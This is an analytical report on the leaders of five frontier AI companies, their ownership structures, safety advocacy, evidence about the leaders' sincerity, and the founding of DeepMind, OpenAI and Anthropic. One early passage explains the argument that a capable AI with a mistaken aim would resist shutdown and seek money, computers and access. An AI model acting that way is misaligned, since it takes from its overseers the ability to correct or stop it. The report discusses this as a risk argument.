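# The values and conduct of frontier AI company leaders, and what safety advocacy has done to how their companies are governed

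## The companies, their leaders and the people who press them on safety

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Outside China, five stand out in late 2026: OpenAI under Sam Altman, Anthropic under Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, xAI under Elon Musk, and Meta under Mark Zuckerberg. These men decide how fast the models improve and which precautions come first, within limits that vary a good deal by company.

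Since about 2010, a loose movement of researchers, donors, employees and campaigners has tried to make AI developers give more weight to severe risks from AI. In this report, "safety advocacy" means this whole effort, whether it works through argument, funding, employment, board seats, campaigning or law. Much of it targets lab governance, meaning the rules and bodies that determine who controls a lab, who can overrule or remove its leaders, and what it must do before training or releasing a model.

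### Who owns and controls the five companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft then held roughly 27% of the shares, the original nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) 26%, and investors and current and former employees the other 47%. Microsoft's and the Foundation's stakes have since fallen to a little under a quarter each. The Foundation's stake matters less than its sole right to appoint the company's directors and its power to replace them at any time. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they are largely overseeing themselves.

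The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year came to about $41 million. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026. The company filed in June to sell shares to the public, though Altman has put the sale off until 2027.

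Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock listing on 19 November, names Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. Anthropic too is a public benefit corporation, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares for that reason. Amazon was to own 14.7% of the stock after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), but their shares generally carry no votes. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put the workforce above 5,000 and the market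 value, nine days after the listing, near $1 trillion.

Hassabis has the least formal power of the five leaders. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, calls it the first AI company whose stated mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so Hassabis runs a division of Alphabet, Google's parent, and Alphabet's management can overrule or replace him.

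Musk and Zuckerberg are at the other extreme. Both rely on dual-class shares, which give the founder many more votes per share than the public gets. Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the website of Webull, a brokerage, while owning less than 15% of the shares. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX has since renamed it twice, most recently as SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before it went public that June, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and he still holds about 82%. xAI is a smaller business than OpenAI. In 2025 it had $3.2 billion in revenue and an operating loss twice that size. Rao and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*, reported in October that Musk was arguing for combining SpaceX with his car maker, Tesla,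 partly to share work on chips and robotics.

Some of the five companies have financial ties to one another. Google competes with Anthropic and owns a seventh of it. Google and Amazon also rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. So a lab that held back could still earn money from a competitor that did not.

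The differences in control matter a great deal to anyone hoping to influence these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that has a legal duty to something besides profit and the power to change the board. Meta and SpaceX each have one man in control whom no shareholder can outvote, so he is the person to persuade.

### The case for concern, and its critics

Advocates worry most about loss of control. Developers train a modern AI model on data and rewards instead of writing its rules by hand, so they cannot look up what it will aim at in a situation that training did not cover. The model could end up with an aim slightly different from the one they intended. Almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has money, computers and access to other systems, so a capable enough system would have reason to resist a shutdown. It would not need to be malicious or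 conscious. Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended a version of it, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the wider worry to general readers.

Advocates also disagree about how much warning people would get. The earliest groups expected a sudden jump. Their favourite analogy, according to Campos and Schiff, was DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which went from poor play at the board game Go to well beyond the world champions after a few dozen hours of training. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with little human work, might produce such a jump across all tasks. From about 2015 a newer group, with Dario Amodei among its leading figures, expected more gradual progress. Gradual progress would let labs study weak models and correct mistakes before the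 models are dangerous, which is a reason to be inside a lab. With a sudden jump, there may be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake.

A person might misuse a very capable model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. People also fear that AI will concentrate power, because a company or government with systems far ahead of everyone else's might escape the checks of courts, elections and competitors. When OpenAI announced its IPO filing, Altman himself wrote that AI should not be in the hands of a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

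Most of the lab leaders publicly accept that AI is a danger. In May 2023 the heads of the top AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Zuckerberg has been the notable exception, dismissing such fears as early as 2017. Because the other leaders say they believe in the danger, advocates mostly argue with them about what their companies should give up because of it.

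Other critics reject the framing altogether. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, objects that talk of AGI treats one possible future as settled, so the public debates how to survive the technology and never whether to build it. The paper also objects to counting all the generations who might ever live, because even a 1% chance of extinction then outweighs every present harm. It argues that the 1% is only someone's opinion, since nobody can observe repeated trials of an event that has never happened.

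The objection about probabilities is a good one, and nobody has fully answered it. The objection about future generations is weaker than it seems, because the concern holds even if only people alive today count. A one per cent chance that all eight billion of them die amounts to eighty million expected deaths. A reader who thinks the chance is nearer one in a million will still side with the critics, and no experiment can settle who is right.

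Loi and colleagues also charge that the focus on extinction suits the companies. They argue that profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, a company can point to its safety research to avoid answering for discrimination, working conditions or energy use. This plausibly explains why executives are comfortable with the subject. It doesn't fit the movement's campaigners well, since the ban on recursive self-improvement that protesters demanded outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing would cost the labs a great deal. The companies' motives for talking about the risk also don't show how large it is.

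### The advocates

The movement started with a few people and very little money. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. By 2005 its staff had concluded that advanced AI might kill everyone, and they began working to prevent it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford the same year. The two institutes supplied much of the vocabulary that labs still use, including "alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Campos and Schiff also record the criticism that only a minority of either institute's members had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit the systems that engineers went on to build.

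Effective altruism brought money and numbers to AI safety. The philanthropic movement, which took its name in 2011, uses evidence and reason to try to work out how to do the most good with a given sum or career. Many of its adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. They put unusual weight on what would have happened without the thing they are assessing. If a second team would have made the same discovery a month later, a grant to the first team brought the discovery forward by one month. People can use the same reasoning to defend working at a lab they believe to be dangerous, because someone less careful would otherwise have the job. That defence is very hard to check because it depends on something that didn't happen.

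The movement's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. By 2023, it had given about $330 million for work on AI risk. Earlier and smaller donors included Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

Other kinds of organisation grew around this funding. Evaluators such as METR test the labs' models for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety organise open letters and public statements, and protest groups call for a pause in development. Some employees also advocate for safety, either while working at a lab or when they leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, was among the protesters at its headquarters in November. Campos and Schiff still class the movement as elite-led, closer to the nuclear safety community than to mass movements such as the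 climate movement.

### Insiders, outsiders and the channels they use

The movement is most deeply divided over the labs. Insiders join them, fund them or sit on their boards, reasoning that the technology is coming and that careful people should be involved. Outsiders press the labs through publicity and law, and many of them think the insiders have made matters worse by lending talent and respectability to a race. Campos and Schiff report both views of OpenAI and Anthropic, that they worry about risk far more than a company like Meta does and that they have done more than anyone else to speed up the development they consider risky.

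Relations had soured badly by the time of Anthropic's listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company has tried to start a "race to the top on safety", in which labs compete to be careful.

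The two sides would still disagree if they were more polite to each other, partly because they differ on how hard it is to make AI safe. Those who think that language models can soon do much of the safety research themselves tend to favour working with labs, and those who think the problem is far harder tend to want development stopped until someone has solved it. The rest of the disagreement is about what would have happened if advocates had acted differently, and they get almost no feedback on that. Environmentalists can count birds or measure the carbon in the air, as Campos and Schiff note. Human extinction, by contrast, could happen only once, and the fact that it hasn't happened yet fits every theory equally well.

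Advocates have tried several channels of influence, which depend to different degrees on the lab's consent. They can shape a company early by supplying founding ideas and money, while it still needs them. A legal structure can bind a company to a purpose, and board seats give someone the power to enforce it, but founders and investors have to agree to both. Staff can refuse to work, or leave. Published commitments, especially the safety frameworks that specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, last only as long as the lab chooses to keep them. Public campaigns don't need the lab's consent, but the lab can ignore them. Law is the only channel that can compel all five companies at once, so they have the most reason to lobby over it.

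### Timeline

Most of the dates up to 2023 appear in *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field.

- **2010:** Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2011:** Oxford academics coin the name "effective altruism".
- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** Musk gives $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute.
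- **December 2015:** Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI.
- **2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- **2019:** OpenAI creates a capped-profit company, which limits investors' returns, and Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- **2021:** The Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
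- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **9 March 2023:** Musk founds xAI.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in AI development; Musk signs it.
- **May 2023:** Heads of leading labs sign the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.
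- **Early November 2023:** Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI Safety Summit.
- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board removes Altman, who returns five days later.
- **2024:** Roughly half of OpenAI's safety researchers leave the company.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI's business becomes a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation.
- **February 2026:** SpaceX buys xAI.
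- **May 2026:** Musk loses a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman; the jury finds that he sued too late.
- **8 June 2026:** OpenAI confirms that it has filed to list its shares.
- **12 June 2026:** SpaceX lists its shares.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares, and more than 100 protesters gather outside its San Francisco headquarters.

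## How far statements and conduct reveal a leader's values

People who ask whether they can trust the head of a lab are usually asking several questions. Does he sincerely believe what he says about the danger of AI, and does he care about it? Is he honest with his board, his staff and the public? Does he have good judgment about which risks are real and which precautions work? How does he respond to incentives once caution starts to mean losing money or control?

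A leader's sincerity, honesty, judgment and conduct don't always go together. A leader who sincerely fears AI might deceive his board because he thinks the cause justifies it. A sincere and honest leader can still be wrong about whether a model is safe, and an insincere one may behave well for years if customers and regulators reward him for it. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, which went to trial in spring 2026, mixed questions of sincerity and honesty. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described it as a fight over whether either man would put AI safety ahead of money and control. But the most damaging testimony about Altman concerned whether he had told colleagues the truth, and a leader who deceives colleagues can still care about safety.

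### Ranking the evidence

Public statements are the weakest evidence, because a leader chooses the words for an audience and risks little by saying them. They also do little to tell lab leaders apart. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly say about AI risks, estimated that 62% acknowledge none, while developers of general-purpose AI acknowledge the most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of the leaders' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Altman's description of superintelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

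Other industries offer some evidence of how well a pledge predicts conduct. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, declared that a corporation should deliver value to everyone it affects, not only to shareholders. Raghunandan and Rajgopal's *Do socially responsible firms walk the talk?* found no evidence that the signatories behaved that way before or after they signed. An earlier summary of the research, Oxford Law Blogs' *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (2021), reported that signatories broke environmental and labour rules more often than others in their industries. JUST Capital's *Here's How the Business Roundtable Stacks Up on Serving its Stakeholders* found the opposite, with signatories scoring 22% better on worker issues and 13% better on environmental ones. But the record of violations is the better guide, because JUST Capital left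 its 100 top-rated companies out of the comparison group, which makes the signatories look better.

Sworn testimony is slightly stronger evidence. The threat of a perjury charge discourages witnesses from lying about things others can check, such as what someone said in a meeting. It does much less when witnesses describe their own character. According to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," but a dishonest man would have said the same. Witnesses may also be recalling events from years earlier and answering questions a lawyer chose.

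Private messages are better evidence of motive than public statements, provided the writer didn't expect them to come out. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a call in September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company. In the notes, Musk says the founders "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". He evidently cared how the change would look, though he may have cared about other things too. People also use private messages to vent, to flatter, or to try out ideas they soon drop. And executives who have been through a lawsuit know that a court may read their later messages.

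Costly choices rank higher still. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, starts from the problem that nobody can credibly reveal what she privately knows or wants if others know she has a reason to misrepresent it. A cost helps when an insincere person would be unwilling to pay it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four ways of paying:

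- **Tying hands:** making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for instance by building facilities to test models.
- **Instalment costs:** taking on a future expense, such as continuing verification.
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that may later earn the money back, such as research into models whose workings people can interpret.

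A promise is the easiest of these for an insincere leader to make, because he loses nothing unless he breaks it and somebody notices. Reducible costs are hard to interpret because the spending might have been good business anyway. Altman's decision in September 2026 not to take OpenAI public that year is ambiguous in the same way. He said the company had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Postponing a huge share sale looks expensive, but companies also do it for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't see how much OpenAI lost by waiting.

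The best evidence of a leader's values is what he does when he expects nobody to check, since he has no audience to impress. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). In Altman's favour, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman sent a note detailing his conflicts of interest before the board updated its policy on them. The public knows about both incidents only through witnesses, so each account is only as reliable as the witness. Hidden conduct also tends to surface through quarrels, leaks and lawsuits, which reveal far more bad behaviour than good.

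### How much one piece of evidence should count

A ranking doesn't say how far to change one's mind. For that, statisticians use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival explanation is true. Multiplying the odds one started with by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if sincere) ÷ P(evidence if strategic)

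"Strategic" here means that the leader talks about risk because it helps the company. Evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however striking it seems.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the odds that a leader's concern is sincere are 1 to 1. He then signs a statement on extinction risk, which 80% of sincere leaders and 60% of strategic ones would sign. This multiplies the odds by 80/60, raising them only to 1.33 to 1, or a 57% probability that he is sincere. He later refuses a lucrative contract on safety grounds, which half of sincere leaders would do, since the money matters to them too, but only 10% of strategic ones. This multiplies the odds by 5, to about 6.7 to 1, or 87%.

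The refusal accounts for nearly all of the result, so the result depends on how much the company really gave up by refusing. If refusing also attracted cautious customers or helped the company recruit, a larger share of strategic leaders would refuse. If that share were 30% rather than 10%, the final odds would fall to 2.2 to 1, or 69%.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that among leaders of either type, those who signed are no more likely to refuse the contract than those who didn't. If anyone willing to refuse the contract would also have signed the statement, the signature adds nothing once the refusal is known, and the odds are 5 to 1, or 83%. If both problems apply, the odds are 1.7 to 1, or 63%, which is not much higher than the signature alone would give. The starting odds matter too, since a sceptic who began at 1 to 4 and accepted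 all the original figures would also end up at 63%.

Nobody knows the real percentages, and they change over time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that talking up extinction would be a risky strategy for an AI company, because it would probably bring more regulation. If so, few leaders would do it for strategic reasons, which makes such talk decent evidence of sincerity. But by September 2026, members of Congress were already demanding action, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. A leader's warning was therefore better evidence of sincerity before politicians took an interest.

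### Problems with the sources

Musk's lawsuit made public much of the private record about OpenAI's leaders, and each side chose the parts that suited it. According to Musk's filing, he insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. In the longer notes that OpenAI selected for publication, he asks how to move from a nonprofit to a "B-corp or C-corp or something", both for-profit companies.

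Claims also come to sound more certain as people repeat them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in his private notes in 2017 that a commitment to the nonprofit would prove "a lie" if the founders switched to a for-profit three months later. The Next Web, a technology news site, dropped the "if" and reported that he had called his public commitment a lie. Even if ten articles repeated this, they would all rest on the same entry in his notes.

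Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses who had said that Altman misled or lied to people. Two of them have interests in OpenAI's competitors, as Musk owns one and Murati now runs another. Not all the accounts were independent, because Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who helped remove Altman in 2023, had relied partly on second-hand reports. Altman's defenders have interests too. Taylor chairs OpenAI, and Joshua Achiam, who testified that Altman had been honest with him, is one of its officials.

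A witness who speaks against his own interest deserves more weight. Markov, one of 12 former OpenAI employees who asked to file a brief in the case, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. That makes greed an unlikely motive, though he could still be mistaken. Murati's September 2022 memo to Altman is also useful, because she wrote it for him alone and long before the trial. But its complaints about "constant panic" and "chaos and churn" are evidence about his judgment as a manager, and only weak evidence about his honesty.

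The verdict in *Musk v. Altman* doesn't help us judge either leader's values. The judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). But the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

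### Whether competition leaves any room for values

All this effort would be wasted if competition forced every leader to behave the same way. On that view, a cautious leader loses customers, staff and investors to a faster rival until he speeds up or is replaced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a collective action problem in which everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down, but any lab that slows down alone falls behind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly agrees. He warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and he promised to take only one of his three steps alone, which was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Limits on the pace of development would have to wait for other companies and governments.

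The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a more detailed theory, "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a responsible company because he plans to make it more profitable and less responsible. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision won't determine the outcome, so even those who dislike the plan sell. Directors anticipate this and make the company less responsible themselves, to keep control. A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders but gave other groups a large stake in profits, especially employees paid in equity and suppliers such as Microsoft. In November 2023, those groups helped get Altman reinstated within days. ProMarket (2024) cites the episode as demonstrating the "overwhelming force of the profit motive".

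The board's failure to remove Altman is weaker evidence than that, because employees may also have backed him out of trust or because they disliked how the board treated him. The episode also involved a board trying to remove a chief executive, so it is little evidence of whether chief executives can keep to their own values under market pressure.

Management researchers have tried to measure how much chief executives matter. They compare many firms over many years and separate out the effects of the year, the industry and the firm before estimating the chief executive's share (Quigley and Graffin, 2017). In the University of Georgia's *Do CEOs deserve all the attention they often receive?*, Quigley put that share at about 25% for profits, up from 6–8% in the 1950s and 1960s. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that most of the measured effect is chance. Fitza argued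 that what remains after the other effects are removed is partly the leader's ability and partly luck, and that the usual methods count both as the leader's effect.

Luck should matter less for social responsibility, because a firm chooses its policies deliberately. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) attributes about 30% of the variation in social responsibility among American firms to their chief executives. The figure depends heavily on the method. If a firm scores 5, 10 and 12 under three successive leaders, the paper's main method compares the second leader with the first, which gives an effect of 5. Older methods compare him with the average of all three, which gives an effect of 1. Other methods put the chief executives' share between 6.8% and 22.3%, although the lowest figure came from only 48 executives who had each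 run at least two firms. The share was somewhat larger in industries that give executives more freedom (32.7% against 27.0%). Musk and Zuckerberg have more freedom than almost any other executive, because no shareholder can outvote them.

These studies make it hard to believe that leaders are interchangeable, but they don't separate the effect of a leader's values from the effects of skill or of the board's reasons for choosing that leader. They also measure only differences, so they would miss a pressure that affected every lab equally. If competition pushed every lab to move twice as fast as was safe, chief executives could still appear to explain a great deal.

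Leaders in the same race differ in what they say publicly. In September 2026 Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and said that each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). These are still only statements, though the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was either a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, or "an election-season psyop".

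Sacks's test is informative only if a lab passes it. If a lab gave up a large amount of revenue to slow down while its competitors carried on, with no obvious commercial benefit, that would be strong evidence that a leader's values can outweigh competition. If no lab did, the leaders might be insincere, or they might be sincere but unable to slow down alone. An enforceable limit on every competitor would distinguish these cases, because slowing down would no longer put a lab at a disadvantage. A sincere leader should welcome the limit and accept strict terms, while an insincere one would praise the idea and lobby to weaken the details. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so on his view the limit would have to cover Chinese labs or keep the slowdown within that lead.

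## How safety arguments and money helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Three of the five companies owe their start partly to people who feared the technology the companies would build. Some steps in this history are documented in emails and other records from the time, while others are known only from what participants told journalists years later, often anonymously. A few links between an idea and a lab are inferences from the order of events.

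### DeepMind

Of DeepMind's three founders, Shane Legg had the best-documented tie to the safety movement. He had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In 2011, a year after DeepMind began, he wrote that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He guessed that the chance of human extinction within a year of AI reaching roughly human level was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

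Demis Hassabis seems to have approached the Singularity Institute's circle mainly for money. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that he spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the August 2010 Singularity Summit because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) says that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. These are recollections, and most of Hodson's sources were anonymous, but in both accounts Hassabis reached Thiel through the institute's circle.

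The safety movement introduced DeepMind to Thiel, who supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million it first raised. Concern about safety is a poor explanation for his investment, although he was an early donor to safety work. According to Hodson, he had said at the 2009 Singularity Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, an explosion of machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive, rather than that robots would rise up.

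Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is a better example of an investor motivated by fear of AI. He was a sceptic until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). A blog post from the time, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), describes him telling a physics conference in Copenhagen that AIs superior to humans would wipe us out. Tallinn's fund skipped DeepMind's first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. SCAI's conference profile *Jaan Tallinn* confirms that he also served as a director.

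Tallinn explained the strategy to Semafor twelve years later: "I want to displace money that doesn't care." His 1% stake can't have displaced much such money. His directorship may have given him more influence, but he could not outvote the larger investors.

Elon Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis frightened him about AI. According to Metz and colleagues, the two had lunch at SpaceX around 2012, and Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk hadn't considered this, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. The story comes from interviews a decade later, so the dialogue may have been embellished, but if it is roughly right, Hassabis's warning about AI helped DeepMind raise money.

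### OpenAI

*Timeline of AI safety* includes two events that spread the safety movement's ideas in the year or so before OpenAI was founded. One was the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the other was a conference in Puerto Rico early in 2015, where the new Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and safety advocates together. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. Both had evidently absorbed its argument before they founded OpenAI. We can only infer that the book or the conference led them to do so, but a reader of Bostrom could as easily have concluded that nobody should build a superintelligent machine yet.

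The founders' reasoning is much better documented, because Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it made their emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers would get start-up-like pay. He also promised to support all regulation.

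A month later Altman proposed that the lab create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he thought the safest future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would govern the lab, and would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. To reduce conflicts of interest, the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. Altman also proposed holding back a letter calling for regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk answered the whole plan with "Agree on all."

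Musk had agreed to the outline of OpenAI by 24 June 2015, before the July party at which Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The popular story of OpenAI's origin, as told by Metz and colleagues, begins with that party and treats a dinner with Altman a few weeks later as the start of the lab. The quarrel with Page may well have hardened Musk's resolve.

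On 20 November Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever would make up the board and elect two outsiders. In his reply, Musk ignored the consent rule, objected to the lab's closeness to Y Combinator, and suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. OpenAI (2024) published the same exchange to show that Musk had doubted the nonprofit from the start.

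The email is good evidence that Altman was thinking about safety in private, when he had no public to impress, though he was also courting a donor who cared about the subject. The clause was a modest safeguard. It covered the release of a technology but not its development, so the lab could have built something dangerous without approval. Three of the people who would judge the danger were also running or funding the project. The email records only a proposal, so it doesn't prove what the final bylaws required.

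OpenAI's founders created it partly out of fear of an AI race, but it was bidding against DeepMind for staff from its first day. On the morning of 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000.

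On 2 January 2016, within a month of OpenAI's founding, someone emailed Musk about interviews in which he and Altman had praised open-sourcing AI, that is, publishing the code for anyone to use. The sender, whose name is omitted from the published version, warned that open-sourcing would not solve the safety problem and that there were good arguments that it was "actually very dangerous". The email linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex that made the case.

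Musk forwarded the essay to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour that it assumed a "hard takeoff", the sudden jump in ability that the earliest safety groups expected. If that happened, and if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever didn't dispute this. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

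The exchange shows that a safety argument could persuade OpenAI's founders in private without changing what they did next. It also suggests that they weren't fully candid, since people who joined for the openness didn't know that part of its purpose was to attract them. But the founders did not hide the whole plan. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker in which he said that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, though he didn't mention that openness was also meant to help with recruitment.

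### The Open Philanthropy grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gained a seat on OpenAI's board in return for a grant. The funder had grown out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) recommended $30 million over three years. Karnofsky took the board seat and, with one other director, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

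Open Philanthropy expected the grant's main benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it a part in shaping OpenAI's approach to safety, and only secondarily from the work the money paid for. This was sensible, because OpenAI was not primarily a safety organisation. Good Ventures noted in its summary that most of the lab's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, an eighth of the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy had expressed "strong reservations" about MIRI's research agenda the year before.

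Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Because of these ties, Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI's safety researchers unusually well but was in an unusually poor position to judge them independently. Disclosing the ties let readers discount its judgment but did not give them a more independent one. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page about the grant before it went online.

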